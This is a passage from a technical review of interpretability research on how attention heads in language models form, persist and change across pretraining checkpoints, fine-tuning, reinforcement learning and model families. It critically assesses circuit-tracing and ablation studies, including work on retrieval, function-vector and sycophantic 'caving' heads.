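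Induction heads can also turn into function-vector heads, which Xu's attention tests would not detect. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task shown by a prompt's worked examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored heads by inserting each head's average output into prompts with shuffled answers, the same kind of causal test that Davidson and colleagues used.

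Many of these heads at first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. Across their 12 finished models, the top 2 percent of heads for each role overlapped little or not at all, but function-vector heads still had higher induction scores than most other heads. Removing function-vector heads also hurt the models' ability to learn from examples much more than removing induction heads did. A head that loses its induction label may therefore have become more important to the model.

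How heads are measured matters here too. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) examined heads in OLMo-2-7B that favour copying an answer over working out the correct one, reselecting them at each checkpoint. Their direct contribution to the output peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and fell below 0.10 by 336 billion. But switching off the selected heads had as large an effect at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion. Heads can affect the output through later components, so a small direct contribution doesn't mean they have become inactive.

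### Heads copied during training

In most training runs, each early head becomes one head in the final model. Depth growth starts with a shallow network and copies layers during training, so one early head can become several. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) grew a model from 4 layers to 36 and compared it with a 3-billion-parameter model that had 36 layers from the start. They trained both models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The copied layers could diverge after each growth step.

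The 12 strongest induction heads in the finished model came from four heads in the original 4-layer network. Ten came from just two of those four, which already had high induction scores before any heads were copied. Scores dropped briefly after the early growth steps and then recovered. One of the two original heads kept a high score to the end but did not make the final top 12, although three of its copies did.

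Strong induction heads in the grown model also recur at the same head number in layers separated by multiples of four, the size of the copied block. The ordinary model lacks this pattern. Since the two models had the same data, this is good evidence that the growth method determined where the induction heads ended up. It does not show that early induction heads generally survive, because the researchers traced the final heads backwards. Like Xu's recall figure, this method would miss strong early heads whose descendants all stopped being induction heads.

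### A jump in retrieval heads that the finished model lacks

Retrieval heads may change later in training, and in a more puzzling way. Bayram counted them at 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, between 84 billion and 3.86 trillion training tokens. Bayram identified them by where each head's strongest attention fell just before the model answered.

The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose steeply to between 300 and 449 and mostly stayed in that range. Bayram describes this as retrieval heads forming abruptly late in training. But about 100 already existed at the first checkpoint, so the data don't show when the first ones formed.

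In the released model, the same paper finds only 87 retrieval heads. It offers no explanation, and a list tracing the different head counts to their test settings leaves out the checkpoint series. There are three plausible reasons for the gap:

- **Later training.** All 45 checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) describes this stage as the main part, at about 4 trillion tokens. The released model has had further training, which could have removed the retrieval pattern from more than 200 heads. That would be a very large change in a comparatively short stage.
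- **Different test settings.** The count depends on the length of the texts and the cutoff. Bayram states that the full detection procedure was repeated at each checkpoint but does not list the text lengths or the cutoff for the series. Text length alone seems an unlikely cause, because the released model had between 81 and 95 retrieval heads across several runs with different lengths and random samples. A lower cutoff could have a much larger effect.
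- **A fault in the measurements.** At step 700,000, after the rise, the count fell to 112 and then returned to between 300 and 400. Neighbouring checkpoints are about 84 billion tokens apart, so the model could have lost and regained these heads in the meantime. But a fall to almost exactly the earlier level, followed by a full recovery, could also come from a problem with one checkpoint or its test.

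Running the same test on the released model and the last checkpoint from the first training stage would show whether later training caused the gap between 87 and more than 300. Until someone does this, the gap is not good evidence that heads lost their role.

The rise might not reflect an improvement in retrieval either. In Bayram's tests, the released model recalls the passphrase perfectly with 87 retrieval heads, so the roughly 100 heads before the jump could have been enough for perfect recall. Bayram did not report recall accuracy or ablate heads at the earlier checkpoints. The count also doesn't identify the heads, so the first 100 could all have kept their role while others joined them, or most could have been replaced, as some induction heads were in Pythia and OLMoE.

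## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to existing heads

Unlike a refit, which is trained separately, a post-trained model inherits its heads from the base model, so researchers can match them by index and expect them to be similar. The residual streams also stay largely compatible. Davidson and colleagues averaged the outputs of task heads in instruction-tuned models and used the averages to steer the base models towards the same tasks. Head outputs from a refit would generally need realigning first.

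What matters here is how far post-training changes the heads, and whether it gives any of them a function they did not have before.

### Tracing circuits during post-training

The main evidence for new heads comes from Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, in two ways and traced a circuit every 100 steps. One run used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate written answers. The other used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each problem, 16 in this case. GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

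advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Park and colleagues also examined models that DeepSeek had already distilled, which here means fine-tuned on answers written by its larger R1 model.

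To find the circuits they used a method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. The method compares a "clean" prompt with a "corrupted" one and scores each edge:

score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · ḡ_v

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of component u on the two prompts. The term ḡ_v measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the input of component v, averaged over steps between the prompts. An edge scores highly if its signal differs between the prompts and the predictions depend on that signal. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then applied a second cutoff. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

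On problems from AIME'24, a 2024 American mathematics competition, the baseline circuit contained 56 heads. Distillation added 32, SFT 34 and GRPO 19. About two thirds of the baseline heads stayed in the circuit after distillation. About half of the heads SFT added had appeared by step 100, and most of the added heads stayed to the end. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tries out heads and drops those that don't help.

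The comparison between SFT and GRPO does not isolate the training method. SFT used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and the main GRPO run used 10⁻⁶, so SFT could change the weights much more at each step. A second GRPO run at five times that rate added about as many heads (20), but it also used different data and fewer epochs.

SFT added new heads mostly in the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-Math, but across the early and middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B. GRPO added few heads in Qwen but many in Llama after step 500. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama needed broader changes because it started out weaker at mathematics. This is a guess, since the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining data. The Llama run added more heads even though its learning rate was a fifth of Qwen's, which suggests that the number of new heads may not measure how much training changed the model.

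### Removing the emergent heads

To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues zeroed the outputs of five to ten of them in the distilled models and compared this with removing heads found only in the baseline's circuit. AMC is an easier mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPQA | AMC |
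|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Baseline only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Baseline only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is about one problem. In the larger model, removing emergent heads raised the score by four problems. With one answer per problem, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of up to about 13 points. Averaging over several answers, as Park and colleagues did, reduces that error, but a difference of one problem is still very little evidence.

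The other results for the smaller model better support the claim, since all four scores fell. But removing the baseline-only heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, removing emergent heads lowered only the AMC score. The table does not show that the emergent heads are generally responsible for the models' new reasoning ability.

Park and colleagues also state that these heads were negligible in the base model, but their own experiments contradict this. When they removed a handful of the SFT heads from the baseline model, its score fell from 56.0 to 0.10 on the MATH benchmark and from 38.5 to 0.05 on AMC. The baseline evidently depended on those heads before any SFT. But losing a few heads can break a model altogether, so the drop doesn't show that these heads were doing mathematics. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions also cut the smaller distilled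 model's scores to zero on all four tests.

Setting a head to zero removes its average output as well as the part that varies with the prompt. A gentler test replaces the output with its average. In a pilot on AMC, doing this to five heads lowered the smaller distilled model's score from about 60 to about 50, whether the heads were emergent or from the baseline group.

### A new function or an old head crossing a cutoff

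A head can enter a circuit without learning anything new. If the cutoff is 0.100 and the score of a head's best edge rises from 0.098 to 0.102, the head now counts as emergent, although that score has grown by only 4 percent. When the circuit keeps a fixed number of edges, a head can also drop out because other heads' scores have risen.

Park and colleagues supplement the lists with a continuous measure. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

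E = (I_after − I_before) / (I_after + I_before)

where I is a head's share of the total edge scores. This should distinguish a small rise from a large one, but I includes only edges that passed the cutoff. In the example above, I_before is therefore zero and E is 1, the same as for a head that started with no effect at all. Calculating E from all the edges would avoid the problem.

The prompts changed along with the weights. For the baseline, the clean prompt contained an answer in the baseline's style ("To determine the molecular ...") and the corrupted prompt contained one in the reasoning style ("Okay, so I have this problem ..."). For the trained models, Park and colleagues swapped the two. A head could have entered the circuit because of this swap.

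The results for Qwen3-8B show that prompts alone can greatly change the number of heads in a circuit. Users can switch this model between a thinking and a non-thinking mode, and its circuit contained many more heads with thinking off. Both modes use the same weights, so training cannot explain the extra heads. Tracing the baseline on the trained models' prompts would show how many emergent heads are also due to prompts.

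Circuits also vary with the sample of data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on 100 resamples of their data, using GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Pairs of circuits from the same model had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, well below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits from both versions of Llama varied more than those from GPT-2 small.

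Paraphrasing the prompts had less effect in that study, with an overlap of 0.80. But *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) used a refined version of the method and found almost no overlap between GPT-2 small's circuits for two groups of sentence templates, even though both groups tested subject-verb agreement. The effect of rewording evidently depends on the wording and the method.

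If distillation kept about 37 of the 56 baseline heads and added 32, the two circuits have an overlap of 37/88, or 0.42. This is lower than the 0.56 from Méloux and colleagues, but they compared edges in much smaller circuits. A head stays in a circuit as long as one of its edges does, so lists of heads should vary less than lists of edges. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, which makes its circuits more vulnerable to sampling noise. Measuring how much of the change is due to noise would require tracing two circuits from one checkpoint on different problems.

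Noise could explain why many heads appeared and disappeared under GRPO, especially if small weight updates left them near the cutoff. It is a poor explanation for the heads that appeared by step 100 of SFT and stayed. SFT probably caused a lasting change, but a consistent difference in the prompts could also produce a lasting difference in the circuits.

### Fine-tuning that strengthens an existing circuit

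Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They listed the contents of seven boxes in each prompt and asked what one of them contained. In Llama-7B, 72 heads matched the full model's 66 percent accuracy when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

They then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. The heads recovered 97 percent of a chat model's accuracy and 88 to 89 percent of two arithmetic models' accuracy, while random sets of heads had almost no accuracy. In the arithmetic models, the original circuit alone scored 72 to 73 percent, higher than the full Llama-7B. Inserting activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into Llama-7B also improved its answers. Fine-tuning apparently made the existing steps work better.

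When Prakash and colleagues traced the arithmetic models' circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus a hundred others. By Park and colleagues' definition, those hundred heads are emergent. The overlap between the old and new circuits is about 72/175, or 0.41, almost the same as the 0.42 for distillation. The two papers report similar changes in the lists of heads but describe them very differently. In the box task, the old heads still accounted for most of the performance, but full performance required the additional ones.

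In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They gave the models false claims, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and measured whether the models followed the prompt or their stored knowledge. The base models followed a short false claim 65 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 37 percent for the instruction-tuned models.

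Despite this large change in behaviour, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after tuning. Only two or three heads per model family switched between favouring the prompt and favouring stored knowledge. When the researchers suppressed or amplified the heads, the models' behaviour changed in the predicted direction in all 36 tests. They conclude that tuning reweights existing heads rather than replacing them.

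The top 50 edges overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61. Resampling the data for a single model can produce similar values, so this is weak evidence that tuning changed the connections. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports new components in middle and later layers, and edges added and removed mostly in middle layers. It has the same problem, because it keeps the top 5 percent of edges at each stage, and small changes in score could look like structural changes.

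*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. The circuits of base and instruction-tuned models shared many of their top edges, only slightly fewer than one model's circuits for low and high anchors shared with each other. Instruction tuning therefore changed the circuit only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

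Other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models support the same conclusion in less detail. Yang and colleagues compared the two versions of three models and found that their lexical task heads largely overlapped and had comparable causal effects. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) studies retrieval-transition heads, which attend to a fact in one language while the model writes it in another. These heads also exist in the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but there they are mostly associated with English.

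This shows that the role exists before post-training, but not that the same heads fill it afterwards. The English bias could be a real difference in function, or it could come from the test, which scores heads only on what the model writes. If a base model answers in English when the prompt calls for German, its heads cannot score for German.

### The same heads with different inputs

Post-training can also change a head's behaviour without changing its weights, because the head takes its input from the residual stream, which earlier layers write to. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this directly in *Many Biases, One Circuit* by studying "caving", in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three of five models, replacing the outputs of eight heads with those they produce when the prompt has no hint reversed 69 to 92 percent of these changes in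 answer.

The researchers then copied the base model's query and output weights for the caving heads into the aligned model. Caving barely changed, so those weights do not explain the difference between the models.

Prompt format explains part of the apparent difference between base and fine-tuned models in caving, or abandoning a correct answer after a misleading hint. Most base models often caved in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answered correctly and so had few correct answers to abandon. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, with no misleading hints, raised caving in chat format to at least the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads already identified in Meta's instruction-tuned model reversed 54 to 73 percent of the caving in the model trained on 200 examples. Someone who tested only in chat format could easily have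 concluded that fine-tuning had created these heads.

Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B from before and after a final reinforcement-learning stage that made the models more responsive to hints. They replaced each checkpoint's attention patterns with the other's in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the suggested answer. For hints such as "I think the answer is B", the swap moved the model's responsiveness 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

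Swapping patterns in 20 random sets of six layers, chosen to avoid the layers already implicated, moved it less than 30 percent. In Tulu, however, some earlier random sets did about as well as the middle layers when they included the layer with the main head that acts on the hint, so the difference between checkpoints can also act through that later layer. The swap is still better evidence of a cause than a comparison of circuits, because the researchers changed only the attention patterns.

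Some heads have larger effects after tuning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Selecting the strongest heads in the tuned model probably exaggerates the increase, since it favours heads whose measured effects happened to be high there. A line fitted to the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase.

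Two other studies suggest that reinforcement learning works through existing heads. In Qwen3's non-thinking mode, the prompt contains an empty thinking block, and only five to seven heads per model give it at least 10 percent of their attention. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour through the heads that attend to this block. *RECAP* (2026) examines heads that attend back to the image in models that handle images and text. A modified training objective concentrated this attention on fewer existing heads without recruiting new ones, while GRPO caused no comparable shift.

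### Which results conflict

A long circuit can gain many heads while its most important ones stay the same, so the lists from Park and colleagues and Pandere and colleagues could both be right. *RECAP* measures attention to images, so it does not refute the claim that GRPO searches among heads for mathematics. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads for following instructions were in earlier layers after post-training, while Pandere and colleagues found that the median layer of their heads moved by at most two. These results do not conflict, because heads cannot change layers during post-training and both describe changes in which heads rank highest for a particular task.

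The main disagreement is over whether the emergent heads were unimportant before post-training. Park and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Prakash and colleagues to differences in task and training method. But even on Park and colleagues' own task, the baseline model collapses without the supposedly emergent SFT heads, which is evidence against their claim that those heads were unimportant before training. A stronger case for a new function would need a head that has almost no effect in the base model, even on the trained model's prompts, but a clear effect after training.

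## Comparisons between model families and successive releases

A new release may be an older model with further training, which starts with the older model's attention heads, or a model pretrained from scratch, which must learn its own. No one appears to have published a score for how stable heads are from one release to the next in either case. Bali and colleagues compared only repeated training runs of the same design. Studies that cover several families or releases count the heads with a given role, compare maps of head scores, or average over all the heads in a layer. None of these methods shows whether a particular head in the old model has a counterpart in the new one.

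Releases also tend to change several things at once, including the attention mechanism itself. *The novelty exposed* (2026), which examines 40 technical reports on open-weight models, gives examples. Qwen2 adopted grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and used bias terms (learned constants) in its queries, keys and values. Qwen3 dropped the bias terms and began to normalise queries and keys. OLMo 2 also normalises queries and keys, and it moved another normalisation step from the input of each block to the output. The training data usually changes as well. The comparisons that follow are between finished models that differ in many ways, rather than experiments that changed one factor at a time.

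### Counting retrieval heads

Bayram counted retrieval heads in four models using the first of the two tests described earlier, which is based on where a head's strongest attention falls just before the model answers. Bayram ran the test on three random samples of texts.

| Model | Keys and values | Total heads | Retrieval heads in each sample | Share in the first sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Separate for each head | 1,024 | 42, 36, 33 | 4.10% |
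| Llama-3.1-8B | Shared by groups of 4 heads | 1,024 | 47, 49, 50 | 4.59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shared by groups of 7 heads | 784 | 59, 58, 63 | 7.53% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Separate for each head | 1,024 | 87, 81, 85 | 8.50% |

All four models have a small share of retrieval heads. Using their copying test, Wu and colleagues also found a small share, 3 to 6 percent, in older Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models. The role itself evidently recurs across families, as weak universality predicts.

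The newer Llama model has more retrieval heads than the older one in all three samples, with an average of 49 against 37, so the choice of texts doesn't explain the difference. In the first sample the counts are closer, at 47 and 42. Bayram wanted to know whether a position-encoding setting affects the number of retrieval heads, but the two models also differ in training data, tokeniser and attention type.

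The exact counts deserve little weight, because the same paper reports 300 to 449 retrieval heads in OLMo-2's late pretraining checkpoints but 87 in the finished model. That difference is far larger than any difference between families in the table.

Even identical counts would not show that two models have the same heads. If Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 each had 42 retrieval heads, every old head might have a close counterpart in the new model, or none might. The new heads could be at different depths, work on different kinds of text, or write something different into the residual stream. The count can also change when little else does. If three weaker heads share the work that one strong head did before, the model gains two retrieval heads but may be no better at retrieval.

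### Removing the heads

Ablation can at least show whether heads with the same label matter equally in different models. As described earlier, switching off the retrieval heads cut recall of the passphrase from 1.00 to 0.00 in OLMo-2 but only to 0.58 in Qwen2.5. Switching off random heads made no difference in either model.

Removing the retrieval heads did less damage in Qwen than in OLMo-2. This is odd because 86 percent of Qwen's heads had a retrieval score of exactly zero, so retrieval seems to depend on relatively few heads, and removing them should do more damage. The test probably misses some of the heads that matter in Qwen. Bayram's second test, which follows attention from the answer back to the passphrase, picked out a largely different set of heads in that model.

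An apparent difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B came from the test used to choose their retrieval heads. Bayram removed part of the position signal from half of each model's retrieval heads. Removing the slowly changing part, which helps to tell distant positions apart, reduced recall more than removing the fast-changing part, by 0.93 in Qwen but only 0.21 in Mistral. Mistral also lost a good deal of recall when other heads got the same treatment, so its retrieval heads seemed neither very important nor very special. When Bayram chose the heads with the second test instead, the difference was 1.0 in both models, and treating other heads in Mistral did no harm. Each of these results rests on a single run.

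The effect also depends on how many heads are weakened. With the first test, weakening 30 of Mistral's 97 retrieval heads had almost no effect (0.005), while weakening all 97 had a large one (0.69). A study that removes the same number of heads from every model may therefore remove most of the retrieval heads in one model and a minority in another.

Bayram did not ablate any heads in the Llama models. Patel and colleagues partly fill this gap by ablating heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ablated either the top 50 retrieval heads or 50 random heads, then tested the models on school mathematics problems (MGSM) and questions about a passage (XQuAD), averaging the results over several languages.

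| Model | Heads switched off | Mathematics | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.7 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 random | 42.0 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 retrieval | 13.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 24.7 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 random | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 retrieval | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Removing retrieval heads did more damage than removing random heads in both models and on both tasks. But removing 50 random heads still lowered Llama's mathematics score by almost a third and Qwen's by almost half, so part of the damage comes from losing any 50 heads. Fifty heads are also a larger share of Qwen's total (6.4 percent) than of Llama's (4.9 percent).

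Wu and colleagues provide the causal evidence for Llama 2. In all the models they ablated, including a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, removing the top 50 retrieval heads brought the score on their recall test below 50, while removing random heads lowered it much less. Both generations of Llama therefore have heads that matter for retrieving information, but the tests differ too much to tell whether these heads matter equally in both.

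### Other roles and circuits

Almost any capable model needs retrieval, but comparing numbers is a narrower task. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines it in models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and finds a clear difference between families. Qwen models had a highly consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads write the signal that the task needs. In other families, the signal emerged much earlier and many components contributed to it. Someone who looked for Qwen's heads in one of those models might find nothing similar, even though the model compares numbers well.

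This is evidence against strong universality between families. It would also be evidence against the weak form if the other families use a different algorithm, rather than the same one in more places. The consistency within Qwen spans several sizes, so simple inheritance of weights is not an obvious explanation.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, studied broader functions in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They broke reasoning questions into steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as retrieval, recall of stored facts, or arithmetic. They trained a small classifier to predict the label from the heads' outputs and measured how much each head contributed to the prediction. In every model, only a small share of heads contributed much to any one function.

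Ma and colleagues identified 59 heads for arithmetic and 139 for inference in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 35 and 98 in Llama-3.2-3B. Most of this difference reflects size, since the larger model has 1,024 heads and the smaller one 672. Arithmetic heads made up 5.8 percent of the total in the larger model and 5.2 percent in the smaller one, while inference heads made up 13.6 and 14.6 percent. Meta made the smaller model by pruning the larger one and training it further, so some of these heads may come directly from the larger model. Ma and colleagues did not match heads between models, so their maps don't show whether any do.

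Their ablations also raise doubts about whether a label means the same thing in each family. They measured the share of answers that stayed much the same when they suppressed a group of heads:

| Model | Heads suppressed | Retrieval answers unchanged | Fact-recall answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 85% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fact recall | 75% | 38% |
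| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fact recall | 71% | 30% |

Suppressing the retrieval heads in Qwen did not affect fact recall. In Llama, it disrupted fact recall at least as much as suppressing the fact-recall heads did, although a graded measure of similarity between answers separated the two groups of heads better. The heads labeled as retrieval heads in Llama may therefore have a more general function than those in Qwen, or the classifier may have sorted Llama's heads less accurately.

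Simple heads in early layers seem to recur more reliably. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes attention patterns with short computer programs. The earliest layers of all four architectures it covers, including GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B, contain the same basic patterns, which depend on a token's position or on a fixed anchor token. This fits Bali and colleagues' finding that first-layer heads have near-identical matches in other refits. But the programs matched Llama-3.2-3B's heads only moderately well, and simple patterns are the easiest for a short program to capture. Some of the agreement could arise because the programs describe the more complicated heads too imprecisely to reveal differences.

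Bali and colleagues found that head stability recovers in the last layers in refits, but *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that different models diverge in late layers. The CKA between models averaged 0.875 in the layers before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 afterwards. The paper concludes that findings about induction heads should carry over between architectures, while findings about late reasoning circuits probably will not. However, CKA compares whole layers, and two models can have similar layers with quite different heads, so the high early figure is weak evidence that findings about induction heads carry over.

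### Inherited weights or a shared recipe

Models in the same family often resemble each other, but they can be related in two ways. One model may be fine-tuned from another's weights, as the chat version of Llama 2 7B was from the base model. Others, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B, share a developer and much of a training recipe but can't share a full set of weights because they differ in size.

Wu and colleagues found a strong correlation (above 0.8) between the retrieval scores of base models and variants that inherit their weights. The variants include a Llama 2 7B with further training on long texts, a chat version of Qwen1.5-14B, and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that they presume Mistral built from the weights of its 7B model. The low correlation between families (below 0.1) is weak evidence about the effect of training recipes, because if Wu and colleagues paired the heads by position,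 even two models trained with the same recipe from different random seeds would show a correlation close to zero.

For example, the correlation of 0.04 from *LEMON*, mentioned earlier, compares Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B. Both models showed a pronounced hallucination signal, but in different places. On one hallucinated token, head 13 of layer 30 scored close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

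Two model families can have their retrieval heads in similar layers even when the correlation by position is well below 0.1. For example, suppose that 4 percent of heads in each of two models are retrieval heads, and that in both models they all lie in the same half of the layers but in unrelated slots within each layer. The correlation between the two sets of labels would be only about 0.04.

A high correlation by position is much more informative, because separate training runs would almost never put the same roles in the same positions. The strong match between Mistral and Mixtral is good evidence that Mixtral inherited its attention heads from Mistral. The same check could show whether any new release with an unchanged layout descends from its predecessor.

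*LEMON* renumbered the heads so that similar ones in different models shared a position, then trained an ordinary classifier on the aligned scores. This classifier detected hallucinations and other misbehaviour less well than the paper's own network, which was designed to ignore the order of the heads. Perhaps many heads have no one-to-one counterpart in another model, or perhaps the procedure paired them badly.

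Maiorca and colleagues compared models in two ways that don't depend on head numbers. First, they measured each head's share of the model's total attention, weighted by the size of its output, and averaged these shares within ten bands of depth. Second, they used the combined attention to each token, described earlier. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of models.

| Relationship between the models | Attention by depth | Attention by token |
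|---|---|---|
| One developed from the other | 0.99 | 0.97 for instruction-tuned versions, 0.94 for versions that add vision |
| Refits of Pythia-410M | Not reported | 0.90 |
| Same family | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Same architecture, different family or developer | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| More distant | 0.37 (different architectures) | 0.76 (different developers, data and tokenisers) |

The depth profiles of a model and its descendant correlated at 0.99, as did profiles of a single model computed from two halves of the documents. Further training evidently barely changed this profile.

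The evidence doesn't show whether architecture matters more than the rest of a developer's recipe. Among models that mostly don't share weights, those in the same family agreed on depth no more than those with the same architecture. But when Maiorca and colleagues measured the size of each head's output instead, the order reversed, with agreement of 0.88 within families and 0.84 within architectures. Averaging by depth removes any information about individual heads, so these figures compare layers.

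The token figures are more useful because they include refits, which share a recipe but no weights. The correlation is 0.76 for distant models, 0.90 for refits and 0.97 for instruction-tuned versions. Taken at face value, a shared recipe alone would account for about two thirds of the extra agreement between a model and its descendant, compared with distant models, and inherited weights would account for the other third.

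That split is only a rough guide. The refits come from one small model, and the Pythia seed comparisons covered longer stretches of text than the other pairs. Refits of the smallest Pythia models agreed less, so refits of a large model might agree more. The same tokens can also matter in models that use different heads, so the recipe's share could be much smaller for individual heads.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) comes closest to comparing successive releases, as it covers all three generations of OLMo. The researchers gave each model 32 tokens from its own training data and counted the text as memorised if the model continued with the next 32 exactly. They then replaced one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much of the continuation changed.

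Which heads mattered depended heavily on the type of text. For each type, such as code or Wikipedia articles, the researchers listed the most important 20 percent of heads. In models with about 7 billion parameters or more, lists for different types had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.14 to 0.24, compared with 0.11 for random lists. Lists for two passages of the same type overlapped by 0.66 or more.

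In OLMo2-13B, 0.4 percent of heads mattered for every type of text tested. Pythia-12B had no such heads, but its test covered 17 types of text and OLMo2's covered 12, so a head had to pass more tests in Pythia. Heads that mattered across many types were most common in the early-middle layers of both models. OLMo2 also had some in later layers, where Pythia's became steadily rarer.

Chen, Han and Miyao compared all the models by averaging head importance within each layer. These layer profiles had a similarity of about 0.9 among Pythia models of different sizes. The profiles of OLMo 1, 2 and 3 also resembled each other, which the researchers describe as inherited training "DNA". The metaphor is misleading, because each generation had its own pretraining corpus and presumably started from new weights. If so, the resemblance would be evidence for a shared recipe.

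The important heads change so much with the type of text that models could also look related partly because researchers tested them on related texts. Memorisation tests have to use each model's own training data, so researchers tested all the Pythia models on texts from one corpus and other families on texts from other corpora. The OLMo corpora differ but share sources, including code, mathematical web pages and Wikipedia. Tests on passages that several families had all memorised would remove this problem.

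### What it would take to match Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

Comparing attention heads in Llama 2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B would require searching for the best matches, even though both models come from the same developer and have 32 layers of 32 heads. That search faces several obstacles.

The first is that the models split text into different tokens. Their attention patterns on the same prompt have different numbers of rows and columns, so their cosine is undefined. One solution is to convert both patterns from tokens to words. For words u and v, where u contains |u| tokens, the weight from u to v would be

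A_word(u, v) = (1/|u|) Σ_{i in u} Σ_{j in v} A(i, j)

This adds up the attention to all tokens in v and averages it over the tokens in u, so each row still sums to 1.

However, the conversion can make identical roles look different. Suppose the first model's tokeniser splits a word into three tokens and the second model's keeps it whole. A perfect previous-token head in the first model attends from the second and third tokens to earlier parts of the same word. At the level of words, it puts two thirds of its weight on the word itself and one third on the word before. The same kind of head in the second model puts all its weight on the word before, so the cosine for that row is only 0.45. Using only texts in which both tokenisers split every word the same way would solve this, but it would exclude many rare words, names and pieces of code.

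In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of four heads shares keys and values, and the shared keys may make the heads' attention patterns more similar. A search through 32 heads in Llama 3.1 may therefore include fewer distinct candidates than a search through 32 heads in Llama 2. The chance level of the best match could then depend on which model is the anchor, so researchers would need to measure it in both directions.

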